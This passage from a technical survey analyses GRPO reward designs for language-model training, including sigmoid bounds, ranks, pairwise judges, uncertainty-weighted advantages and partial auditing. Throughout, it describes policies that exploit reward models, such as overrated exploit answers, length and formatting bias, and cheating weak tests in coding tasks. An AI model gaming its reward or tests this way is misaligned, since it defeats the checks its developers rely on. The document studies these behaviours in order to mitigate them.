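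$$\hat A_i \approx -\,\frac{e^{-d_i} - \text{mean}(e^{-d})}{\text{std}(e^{-d})}$$

The typical lead $m$ has disappeared. Suppose training raises all four scores in the example by 5 points, to 6, 7, 8 and 14, while the reference stays at 1:

| | Scores 1, 2, 3, 9 | Scores 6, 7, 8, 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the sigmoid rewards | 0.215 | 0.003 |
| Advantages without the division | −0.28, −0.05, 0.10, 0.22 | −0.0042, 0.0000, 0.0016, 0.0025 |
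| Advantages with the division | −1.29, −0.22, 0.48, 1.03 | −1.41, 0.02, 0.54, 0.85 |

Without the division, the push would drop to about a seventieth of its earlier size. The division keeps it at full strength, even though the policy is now in the range where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. The sigmoid still reduces the exploit's share of the push, but it no longer slows training. Prompts where the policy is far ahead also count as much as those where it is still behind.

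A hard ceiling of 5 turns scores of 6, 7, 8 and 14 all into 5, so their advantages are zero and training on that prompt stops. But if one answer out of eight scores 4.9 and the rest reach the ceiling, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −2.47.

Saturation can also let a minor reward term dominate the advantage. If the sigmoid rewards have a standard deviation of 0.003 and an independent formatting penalty has one of 0.02, the penalty supplies 98% of the variance. Wang proves more generally that a saturated signal's contribution to the advantage vanishes, and that dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the other term up to the advantage's usual size.

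Removing the division by the group's standard deviation lets the bound discourage further score increases again. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the policy must gain 0.16 points of score per nat of KL to offset the penalty when it is level with the reference, and about 6 points per nat when it is 5 points ahead. Another remedy is to set a minimum value for the divisor. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a floor of 0.1 when it standardizes a different quantity, a score for signs of hacking in the model's internal activations. In the example, the same floor would leave the first group's advantages unchanged and shrink the second group's to between −0.04 and 0.03. A fixed floor is easier to choose for rewards between 0 and 1 than for raw scores, whose scale differs between reward models.

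Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation would only partly help. It keeps the difference between prompts where the policy is far ahead and those where it isn't, but if the policy is far ahead on every prompt, the batch's standard deviation shrinks too, and the division enlarges all the gaps again.

A developer could also apply the correction after the division. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* shows how much the order can matter when a stricter checker inspects only a sample of answers and scales up its penalties to account for the answers it skips. In the earlier group of four cheats and four failures, applying the penalties before the division left an expected push toward cheating of +0.016, compared with −0.468 when the checker inspected every answer. Rescaling the change in advantages after the division removes this bias.

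### Tests on other bounded rewards

The argument about saturation is a derivation. A direct test would train the same policy twice on sigmoid scores from a preference reward model, once with the division and once without. The closest experiments used other kinds of bounded reward.

Wang's household-task agents are the clearest case of training collapsing despite a bounded bonus. Their bonus for better predictions could change an attempt's total reward by at most the bonus's coefficient, so it satisfied Fu and colleagues' first principle. All eleven runs that kept both this bonus and the ordinary division collapsed. Gradually lowering the coefficient during training didn't prevent the collapse.

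*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of respondents who had named an item, which can take many values between 0 and 1. If only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same normalized advantage whether one of 40 people named the item or all 40 did. One run on Llama-3.2-3B diverged, with its KL rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The reward kept improving when advantages were normalized with a batch-level scale instead.

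That run also lacked a control on length. With the control, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally under the group-level division, and the division even helped. The paper therefore treats the amplification as a worst case. It still uses a reward of 0 or 1, because such a reward can't produce arbitrarily small gaps between scores.

*AlphaBet* (2026) compared training with and without the division on forecasts of real events. One of its two rewards was the Brier score, which is bounded and penalizes a forecast $p$ by $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and by $p^2$ if it doesn't. If the event happens with probability $q$, raising the forecast slightly changes the expected reward at a rate of $2q(1-p) - 2(1-q)p = 2(q-p)$. This rate is zero at $p = q$, so the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

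Dividing by the spread makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the average push becomes proportional to $2q-1$. This is positive for any event more likely than not, so forecasts keep moving toward certainty. In the experiment with GLM-4.5-Air, the division did make the forecasts too extreme. It worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic score, while the accuracy of the model's top choice hardly changed. The Brier score's incentive for honesty depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, as does a sigmoid's saturation.

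These rewards didn't come from preference models, and a learned score adds noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards does most harm when noisy scores lie close together. Saturated scores may therefore be a risky case, because the sigmoid is designed to bring them close together. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, which kept the division, the sigmoid helped less than it did under PPO.

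### Bounded scores in GRPO training

Some GRPO runs bound the score without a reference answer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) applies a plain sigmoid to the output of a 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model. The model's scores have an arbitrary offset on each prompt, which subtracting the group's mean would normally remove. Here the sigmoid comes first, so the offset determines which part of the curve the scores fall on. If the reward model scored answers to one prompt 12 points lower than answers to another, the same gaps of 1, 1 and 6 points would produce the advantages in the last row of the earlier table, where the exploit receives the maximum.

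Comparing each answer's score with that of a reference answer to the same prompt removes this problem, because both scores have the same offset. Li, Lou and colleagues used a reference answer in their length-controlled chat runs.

*RRC* (2026) describes a common way to get a bounded score from a generative reward model. The current policy writes a reference answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and each sampled answer's reward is the probability the judge assigns to preferring it over the reference. The reference improves along with the policy, so typical answers should stay near 0.5, where the probability curve is steep enough to keep the gaps between scores from becoming tiny. The curve can still compress the score of an answer that is far better than the policy's usual ones. But because the reference moves, the reward never levels off as the policy drifts, so the bound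 wouldn't slow gradual exploitation of the reward model even without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

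## Replacing scores with ranks or pairwise wins

A developer can also discard the sizes of the score gaps and train GRPO only on which answers beat which. An answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points then has no more influence on training than one it overrates by 10. But a lead too small to mean anything counts as much as a clear win, and an exploit that ranks first still gets the largest advantage.

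### Three ways to build the reward

The simplest version needs only the reward model's usual scores:

1. The reward model scores the $K$ answers in a group.
2. The training code sorts the scores and replaces each with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to $K$ for the highest.
3. GRPO subtracts the mean rank and divides by the standard deviation of the ranks.

A second version keeps some of the information in the gaps. The code subtracts every other score in the group from an answer's own score, passes each difference through a sigmoid and averages the results:

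$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

This is Fu and colleagues' PAR reward with the rest of the group as the reference answers.

The third version replaces the reward model with a pairwise judge, usually a language model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge compares every pair, and each answer's reward is its within-group win rate, the share of the other answers that it beats:

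$$w_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(o_i \succ o_j)$$

If the judge's comparisons are consistent, the best of eight answers wins all seven of its comparisons, the next wins six, and so on down to zero. These win counts are ranks on another scale, and the normalization removes the scale, so the advantages are the same as with ranks. Pairwise judging can still work better than ranking scores if the judge orders the answers more accurately.

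### Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 9

The table shows the advantages for the earlier group of four answers, again using the standard deviation with $K-1$ in the denominator. The last column is for a group with the same pattern of scores but gaps a hundred times smaller.

| Reward | Divided by spread? | Scores 1, 2, 3, 9 | Scores 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Yes | −0.77, −0.49, −0.21, 1.46 | −0.77, −0.49, −0.21, 1.46 |
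| Rank or win rate | Yes | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 |
| Averaged sigmoid | Yes | −1.00, −0.45, 0.10, 1.34 | −0.77, −0.49, −0.21, 1.46 |
| Win rate | No | −0.50, −0.17, 0.17, 0.50 | −0.50, −0.17, 0.17, 0.50 |
| Averaged sigmoid | No | −0.37, −0.17, 0.04, 0.50 | −0.009, −0.006, −0.002, 0.017 |

As before, the answer that scored 9 is an exploit and the one that scored 3 is the best honest answer. With ranks instead of raw scores, training makes the honest answer more likely rather than less. The exploit's advantage is still three times as large as the honest answer's, but it would be no larger if the exploit had scored 9,000.

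Ranking helps more in large groups, where a raw score can produce a much larger advantage, up to 7.9 in a group of 64. With ranks and no ties, the top answer's advantage is 1.43 in a group of eight and 1.69 in a group of 64, and it never exceeds 1.73 at any group size.

Ranking also restores differences that an outlier would hide. In an earlier group of eight answers, an exploit scored 9, a better answer scored 2 and six weak answers scored 1, which gave the better answer an advantage of −0.04. If ranks replace the scores and the six tied answers share their average rank, the advantages become 1.34 for the better answer, 1.87 for the exploit and −0.53 for each weak answer.

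However, a reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores. If tiny differences separate the six weak answers, ranking spreads their advantages evenly from −1.43 to 0.61, and training reinforces two of them even though they scored barely higher than the other four. In any group without ties, half of the answers rank above the middle, however similar they are.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation doesn't help when ranks replace scores. Without ties, the ranks in a group of $K$ always have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K(K+1)/12}$, so the division scales every prompt's advantages by the same constant. This changes the step size but not the relative weight of prompts with clear differences and prompts with meaningless ones.

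Of the comparison-based rewards in the table, only the averaged sigmoid without division by the spread produces small updates when responses have nearly equal scores. The sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero, so small gaps in score stay small in the reward unless the algorithm divides by the spread.

### Groups of two

With two answers per prompt, standard GRPO already uses only which answer scores higher. Switching to ranks, averaged sigmoids or win rates would therefore change nothing if the judge and the reward model rank the same answer higher.

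Vojnovic and Yun connect this case to Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against its own answers. Let $P$ be the probability that an answer from the updated policy beats one from the policy that generated the group. Without clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO with $K = 2$ maximizes $2P - 1$, which is equivalent to maximizing $P$, as Nash learning does. The two methods differ in their KL penalties.

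### What the comparisons cost

For a group of eight responses, computing ranks or averaged sigmoids takes eight runs of the reward model plus arithmetic. A pairwise judge needs 28 comparisons, or 56 if it reads each pair in both orders.

Comparing each pair in both orders matters because judges can favour an answer for its position. In *Writing-Zero*, an Alibaba study of creative writing, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. If the code shuffles the order, this bias mostly adds noise, because an answer's position is then unrelated to its content.

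*Pref-GRPO* measured how many more requests and how much more time pairwise judging takes in image generation. With groups of eight, each training step needed 112 requests to the pairwise judge, compared with 32 to a model that scores one image at a time. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds instead of 3. With groups of sixteen, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

Another scheme needs fewer comparisons because it compares every answer with a single anchor. The anchor can come from outside the group or be one of the group's own answers, in which case a group of eight takes seven comparisons. Jia and colleagues' algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one of the group's answers at random. An answer gets an advantage of +1 if the judge scores it above the anchor in every vote and −1 otherwise. BRPO doesn't normalize these values further.

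If the judge orders the answers consistently, a random anchor gives advantages that are, on average, in the same proportions as with ranks. For the answers that scored 1, 2, 3 and 9, the averages over all possible anchors are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. But if a single draw picks the exploit as the anchor, all three honest answers get −1, so the best of them gets the same advantage as the worst.

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a story writer with GRPO, using a randomly chosen story as an anchor. The anchor gets a reward of 0, and a generative reward model scores each of the other stories against it. Training also includes a supervised loss on example stories, which could itself limit how far the policy drifts.

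### Ranked rewards for summaries and chat

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, rank the scores of an ordinary reward model. They argue that preference data teach such a model which of two answers is better more reliably than by how much. If $\rho_i$ is an answer's place in the group, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{K-1}$$

In a group of eight, the advantages run from 2 to −2 in steps of 0.57.

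The GOPO experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on TL;DR summaries or UltraChat conversations with eight answers per prompt and a Skywork reward model. GOPO's proxy reward was higher than GRPO's throughout training. In comparisons after the same number of training steps, a language-model judge also preferred GOPO's answers at most checkpoints.

The judge is independent of the reward model, but this comparison doesn't show that ranking slows exploitation. In the three settings described in detail, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward after 100, 175 and 250 steps, sooner than GRPO did. At that point, GOPO's answers won 52% of comparisons with those of the final GRPO policy. The two methods therefore gave answers of about the same quality at equal proxy reward.

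Part of the extra speed may come from larger updates. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the average squared advantage is

$$\frac{4(K+1)}{3(K-1)}$$

times as large as GRPO's, or 1.71 times for a group of eight. That makes a typical advantage about 31% larger, and the policy's KL also rose more steeply. At the same $\beta$, the larger advantages weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. GRPO with a higher learning rate and a lower $\beta$ might have closed some of the gap.

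### Win rates for image generators

*Pref-GRPO* trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. A pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compared the images, and each image's win rate was its reward. One baseline used scores from UnifiedReward, which rates one image at a time. Another converted those scores into win rates, which changes the form of the reward but keeps the reward model.

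UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether an image follows its prompt. Like the other measures in the table, it was not used in training.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rate from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
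| Win rate from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Converting the scores into win rates raised the UniGenBench result by 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise judge raised it by another 5.1. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the new judge. The paper nevertheless credits the comparative objective as the main stabilizing factor, because training on UnifiedReward scores made the images unnaturally dark and using win rates from the same scores largely prevented this.

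Three independent quality measures, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, all rose even in the run where reward hacking turned the images dark. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. UniGenBench did fall in that run, from 61.30 to 58.77, but the three quality measures still rose. The evidence that win rates reduce reward hacking therefore comes mainly from looking at the images.

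The paper's explanation is also incomplete. It argues that win rates spread widely between 0 and 1, so GRPO no longer divides by a tiny standard deviation. But if the judge consistently prefers one of two nearly identical images, their win rates differ as much as those of two clearly different images. Win rates can help by limiting outliers, or because the judge is more accurate, but they don't stop small differences between images from producing large advantages.

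The researchers also flipped 10% of the judge's verdicts at random. The UniGenBench result fell only to 67.92, still well above the results of the runs trained on scores. Random flips partly cancel across comparisons, so this test is weak evidence of how training would go with a judge that always favours the same flaw.

### Random anchors for creative writing

Jia and colleagues built their pairwise judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B-Base. For each pair of answers, it writes criteria suited to the prompt, then writes a critique and scores each answer from 0 to 10. To limit position bias, they started from examples that Claude had judged correctly in both orders. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the judge's agreement with known preferences.

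Jia and colleagues compared two writing policies trained from the same base model, one with BRPO and the other with GRPO on a scalar reward model. They scored both policies during training with a separate reward model. The BRPO policy improved consistently, and they report that it resisted reward hacking much better than the GRPO policy. They say policies trained on scalar rewards often add long explanations of how well a text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't.

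The second evaluator used in this check is also a learned reward model and may share some of the same biases. The comparison changed the judge, the form of the reward and the way of computing advantages at once, so it supports the system as a whole but doesn't show what the random anchor contributed.

*UniCreative* (2026), which also trains creative writers with a generative pairwise judge, argues that comparing answers reduces both bias towards verbosity and variance from differences in prompt difficulty. GRPO already reduces that variance by subtracting the group's mean reward. Whether comparison reduces verbosity bias depends on the judge, because a judge that prefers longer text will also pick the longer answer in a pair.

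### A contest with a fixed total

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the win rates in a group always add up to $K/2$. The average reward therefore stays at 0.5 throughout training, however much the answers improve or deteriorate. Unlike an ordinary proxy reward, it can't be used to tell whether the policy is learning.

A reward with a fixed average has a gradient of zero, yet GRPO still changes the policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* explains why. Let $q(y)$ be the win rate that answer $y$ can expect against rivals drawn from the current policy. Since the total is fixed, the rivals can expect $K/2 - q(y)$ between them. The true gradient of the average reward credits an answer with both amounts:

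$$q(y) + \Big(\frac{K}{2} - q(y)\Big) = \frac{K}{2}$$

This is the same for every answer, so it favours none of them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which gives the rivals' rewards a weight of $-1/(K-1)$ instead:

$$q(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\Big(\frac{K}{2} - q(y)\Big) = \frac{K}{K-1}\,q(y) + \text{constant}$$

Training therefore makes an answer more likely if it tends to beat the policy's other answers. The paper calls this a zero-sum tournament. The factor $K/(K-1)$ matters only when a developer adds another reward. The win rate's effective weight, relative to an ordinary score, is then 14% larger than its coefficient in a group of eight and double its coefficient in a group of two.

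Training settles when every answer the policy still gives has an expected win rate of 0.5 against the policy as a whole. If the judge orders all answers consistently and there is no KL penalty, the only stable result is a policy that always gives the top-ranked answer. If the policy still gave any other answer, the top-ranked one would beat it and keep gaining probability.

The paper's experiments used rewards for diversity and for matching survey responses, so this result for win rates is supported only by the algebra. One run shows how strongly training in small groups can concentrate a policy. The reward multiplied a quality score by a bonus for answers that differed from each other. With groups of two, both answers get the same bonus, so the bonus can't change which one wins. The average number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65. When asked for a random prime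 number below 50, the trained model chose 23 seven times out of ten.

A KL penalty keeps some probability on other answers, but using ranks makes the penalty less effective against small biases. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the exploit scored 0.08 higher and had a reference probability of 1%. With an exact KL penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ and no division, raw scores would raise that probability to about 7%. Win rates based on those scores would raise it above 99.9%, while averaged sigmoids would raise it only to 1.6%, partly because they shrink small gaps to a quarter of their size. If the exploit scored 8 higher instead, its probability would end above 99.9% under all three rewards.

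### Consistent bias and circular preferences

None of these methods corrects a wrong ranking. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, argues that any pair ranked in the wrong order gives GRPO a misleading training signal. For example, if a judge always prefers the answer with more headings, the answer with the most headings wins all seven of its comparisons in the group.

Ranking can make a slight bias worse. In the earlier group of eight equally good answers, where the reward model slightly favoured length, ranks give exactly the same advantages as standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO's push toward length was about twenty times weaker, but ranking the scores first would remove that difference.

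Pairwise comparisons exaggerate small differences less than ranks do if the judge's verdicts vary. Suppose one of eight answers has a bulleted list that adds 0.08 points to its score, and the answers are otherwise equal. Ranking by score always puts that answer first, which gives it an advantage of 1.43 if tiny score differences separate the others. A judge that chose it in only 52% of comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, would give it an average advantage of roughly 0.1. However, many language-model judges give nearly the same verdict each time, so an answer they only slightly prefer can win every comparison.

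A pairwise judge can also have circular preferences, which scores can't produce. It might prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its warmth. Suppose the policy gives A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. If a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win, the expected win rates of A, B and C are 55%, 35% and 60%. Training favours C because it beats the common answer A. Once C is common, training favours B, and once B is common, it favours A again.

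The tournament paper shows that for such preferences the update isn't the gradient of any objective, so training doesn't move towards a best policy. A policy that gives each of the three answers equal probability would stay unchanged, but a policy that starts elsewhere can keep circling it. A KL penalty can end the cycle. Vojnovic and Yun note that the game behind Nash learning from human feedback, which includes such a penalty, has exactly one equilibrium.

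## Weighting each update by how far its score can be trusted

Ranks and win rates limit how much one overrated answer can affect the policy, but they treat every comparison as equally reliable. Other methods keep the reward model's scores and give them less weight where separate evidence suggests a mistake. That evidence can come from inside the reward model, a second assessment of the same answer, or a stronger evaluator. Evidence that is easier to obtain is more likely to share the reward model's errors.

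### Signs of doubt in the reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and lowering the reward when they disagree. Its uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) subtracts a multiple of the variance of their scores from the average score. Suppose three reward models score an exploit 9, 3 and 3. The average is 5 and the variance is 8, so with a weight of 0.5 the reward drops to 1. If all three score it 9, the variance is zero and the reward stays at 9. Each model's scores have an arbitrary offset, so they need to be shifted to a common zero, for example by subtracting each model's group mean, before the variance can measure disagreement.

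Pan and colleagues instead train one reward model to output a range of plausible ratings. They adjust the width of the range until it contains the true rating for a chosen fraction of held-out answers. Answers with a wide range then get less weight in GRPO. The guarantee that ranges will contain the true rating at the chosen rate assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones, which stops being true as the policy drifts.

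Two other methods look for answers unlike the reward model's training data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the features $e$ that the reward model computes just before its last layer turns them into a score. Their uncertainty estimate is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

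where the sum runs over the answers in the preference data, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $b$ sets the overall size. If the squared features in some direction add up to 10,000 over the data, a unit step in that direction has an uncertainty of about $b/100$. If they add up to only 4, it is about $b/2$. The method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the least favourable last layer that is consistent with this uncertainty. It picks one such layer for all the answers together, which is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about each answer separately.

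In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to predict the next token in the preference data as well as the score. They treat a token as unsupported if the reward model gives it essentially no probability. Their method, BSPO, assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. In their experiments, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons when answers contained only supported tokens and in 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. BSPO applies its correction through a critic, which GRPO does not have.

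### When a small change would reverse an update

Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, which measures how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage. The method needs neither the preference data nor a second reward model.

Let the score be $r = w^\top h + c$, where $h$ stands for the answer's features and $w$ for the weights of the last layer. Subtracting the group's mean, as Dr. GRPO does, gives

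$$A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$$

Changing $w$ by $\delta$ changes this advantage by $\delta^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. A change of length $\tau$ has the most effect when it points along $h_j - \bar h$, and it then moves the advantage by $\tau\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The sign flips when this amount reaches $|A_j|$, so the smallest change that can flip it has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

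This radius is small if the answer scores close to the group's mean or if its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO then supposes that the last layer could be off by any change of length up to $\epsilon$, and replaces each advantage with its least favourable value:

$$\tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right)A_j$$

If $\Delta_j$ is below $\epsilon$, the weight in brackets is negative, and training moves the answer's probability in the opposite direction from the one its score would normally produce. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to a quantile of the radii in the batch, so a quantile of 0.25 reverses the updates for a quarter of the answers.

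Take the earlier group with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 9, in which 9 is an exploit and 3 is the best honest answer. Suppose the exploit's features lie 20 units from the group's mean and the others' lie 7 units away. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the result is:

| Score | Advantage | Feature distance | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.75 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −1.35 |
| 2 | −1.75 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
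| 3 | −0.75 | 7 | 0.11 | −0.87 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 5.25 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.25 |

The exploit loses three-quarters of its advantage, and training now reinforces the best honest answer. But if the exploit's features were also only 7 units from the mean, its radius would be 0.75 and it would keep 73% of its advantage, a larger share than any other answer keeps.

The reversal is strongest when the reward model's scores barely differ. At a distance of 7, an advantage of +0.01 becomes −1.39. This counteracts tiny systematic score gaps, such as a slight bonus for length, but it counteracts small real improvements just as much.

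The formula considers only the last layer, so it gives an upper bound on the radius for the whole reward model. As a check, the team randomly perturbed all the reward model's weights. The last-layer radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often an advantage kept its sign.

### How SignCert-PO compares

In their gold-model experiments with Dr. GRPO, Ono and colleagues tested all of these methods except Pan and colleagues'. The table gives final win rates against the datasets' reference answers.

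| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
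| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six columns. BSPO wins the sixth by 12 points, and SignCert-PO also falls slightly below plain Dr. GRPO there. SignCert-PO's leads on the two 3-billion-parameter models are within the variation between seeds. Its clearest gains are on Pythia 1B and on AlpacaFarm with the smaller Qwen model, where Dr. GRPO had overoptimized badly. Some of the UWO and BSPO results come from single runs, and the team had to write its own versions of BSPO and AdvPO.

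The ensemble did worst on Pythia 1B, ending below the starting model's 15.7%. It used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but an ensemble of three full-sized ones did no better, at 5.9%.

Most of SignCert-PO's gain on Pythia 1B comes from avoiding the collapse. Its best win rate during training averaged 62.1%, only 6 points above Dr. GRPO's 55.8%, but its final win rate was 39 points higher. SignCert-PO didn't remove the need for a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, gold reward collapsed under both methods.

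Feature distance explains less of the gain than one might expect from the formula. The answers with the smallest weights mostly had small advantages, and their feature distances were close to average. A version that weighted answers only by the size of their advantage reached 54.3%.

The team chose every method's settings by win rate under the gold model, so a developer without a gold model would have to guess them. SignCert-PO is sensitive to its quantile. On Pythia 1B, its win rate was 20.3% at a quantile of 0.1 and 60.0% at 0.4, but on Qwen2.5 1.5B it fell from 66.0% to 60.1% between the same quantiles.

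Ono and colleagues write that the method doesn't hurt when the reward model is already reliable, but one of their sweeps suggests otherwise. When the proxy learned from twenty labelled pairs per post, Pythia 1B had a lower win rate at all six quantiles than the 64.1% it reached with Dr. GRPO. At a quantile of 0.4, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's answers was the highest in the sweep (69.2%), but the win rate was the lowest (43.0%). These are single runs with an overfitted proxy. Still, a reward model can remain accurate on a policy's answers because the policy has improved little.

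Periodically retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers did nearly as well as discounting its scores. Retraining raised Dr. GRPO's win rate on Pythia 1B to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%. Unlike retraining, SignCert-PO needs no new labels, and it adds almost no time per step.

### How one bad score changes the other answers' advantages

SignCert-PO adjusts each advantage after subtracting the group's mean. By then, an overrated answer has raised the mean and lowered the other answers' advantages. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a doubtful score should lose its influence before the group's statistics are computed.

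They compare the options on a group in which all the answers score 0 except one outlier. Suppose there are eight answers and the outlier has a reliability weight of 0.01. With standard deviations that divide by $K$, the advantages are:

| Use of the weight | Outlier | Each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Multiply the advantages after normalization | 0.026 | −0.38 |
| Use a weighted mean and standard deviation, then multiply | 0.26 | −0.038 |
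| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 | at most 0.0014 in size |

Multiplying by the weights after computing the advantages almost removes the push toward the outlier, but training still pushes the other seven answers down at full strength. Using a weighted mean and standard deviation only partly solves this, because the weighted standard deviation shrinks along with the outlier's weight, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences from the mean.

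STAR-GRPO works in four steps:

1. Two evaluators, or one evaluator given the answer in two forms, score each answer. The first score is the training score and the second is the anchor.
2. If the training score exceeds the anchor by more than a tolerance, the answer's weight $w_i$ falls exponentially from 1 toward 0.
3. The algorithm finds a centre $\mu$ for the group's scores that gives low-weight answers little influence.
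4. It computes each advantage from the distance to that centre, with a hard limit on its size.

In one experiment, the settings gave a weight of 1 to an answer whose training score was 0.1 above the anchor, 0.49 to one that was 0.2 above and 0.07 to one that was 0.3 above. The advantage is

$$A_i = \bar w\,\frac{w_i}{\nu}\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{1+x_i^2}}, \qquad x_i = \frac{z\,(r_i-\mu)}{v\sqrt{K_{\text{eff}}}}$$

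Here $\bar w$ is the average weight in the group, $\nu$ is the square root of the average squared weight, $z$ is a tuning constant and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of reliable answers. The last fraction lies between −1 and 1, and $\bar w$ never exceeds $\nu$, so no advantage can exceed $w_i$ in size. The factor $\bar w$ also weakens the whole update when every answer in a group looks doubtful. GRPO enlarges tiny score gaps on a single prompt, and sharing the scale $v$ across the batch avoids this.

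### Two tests of paired scores

Tian and colleagues' first experiment involved a technical exploit in which the policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the reward model came from the Qwen family, which uses different token IDs. The baseline passed the policy's token IDs to the reward model without converting them, so the reward model scored different text from what the policy had written. Under GRPO, this faulty score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and by step 235 the answers had reached the 2,048-token limit.

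With STAR-GRPO, the score for the correctly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. However, STAR-GRPO trained on that correct score and used the faulty one only to compute weights. The average weight never fell below 0.98. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from fixing the reward rather than from the weighting.

The second experiment is more informative because both methods optimized the same flawed score. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with 16 answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a rubric, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite provided the anchor by grading each answer without a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, served as the judge.

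| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO raised the independent score by 17% while the training score fell slightly, as expected if the policy exploited its training judge less, but three-quarters of the gap between the two scores remained. STAR-GRPO also used two judges while GRPO used one, so the gain may have come from the extra information rather than the weighting. Training on the average of the two judges' scores would have been a useful control.

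### Spending a budget on stronger checks

A stronger evaluator can settle some of these doubts, but running it on every answer may take too many resources. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* studies how to use it on only some answers. The experiments used LeetCode programming problems and an arithmetic task called Countdown-Code. In both, a policy could pass a weak automatic test by cheating, and a stricter automatic test could detect the cheating. The experiments did not use a learned reward model.

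On the arithmetic task, an answer that passes the weak test earns 1.2 and a well-formed failure earns 0.2. The paper gives a caught cheat −0.8, which is as far below a failure's score as 1.2 is above it. In a group made up only of caught cheats and failures, this reverses every advantage. If caught cheats got 0.2, all the scores in such a group would tie and training would do nothing.

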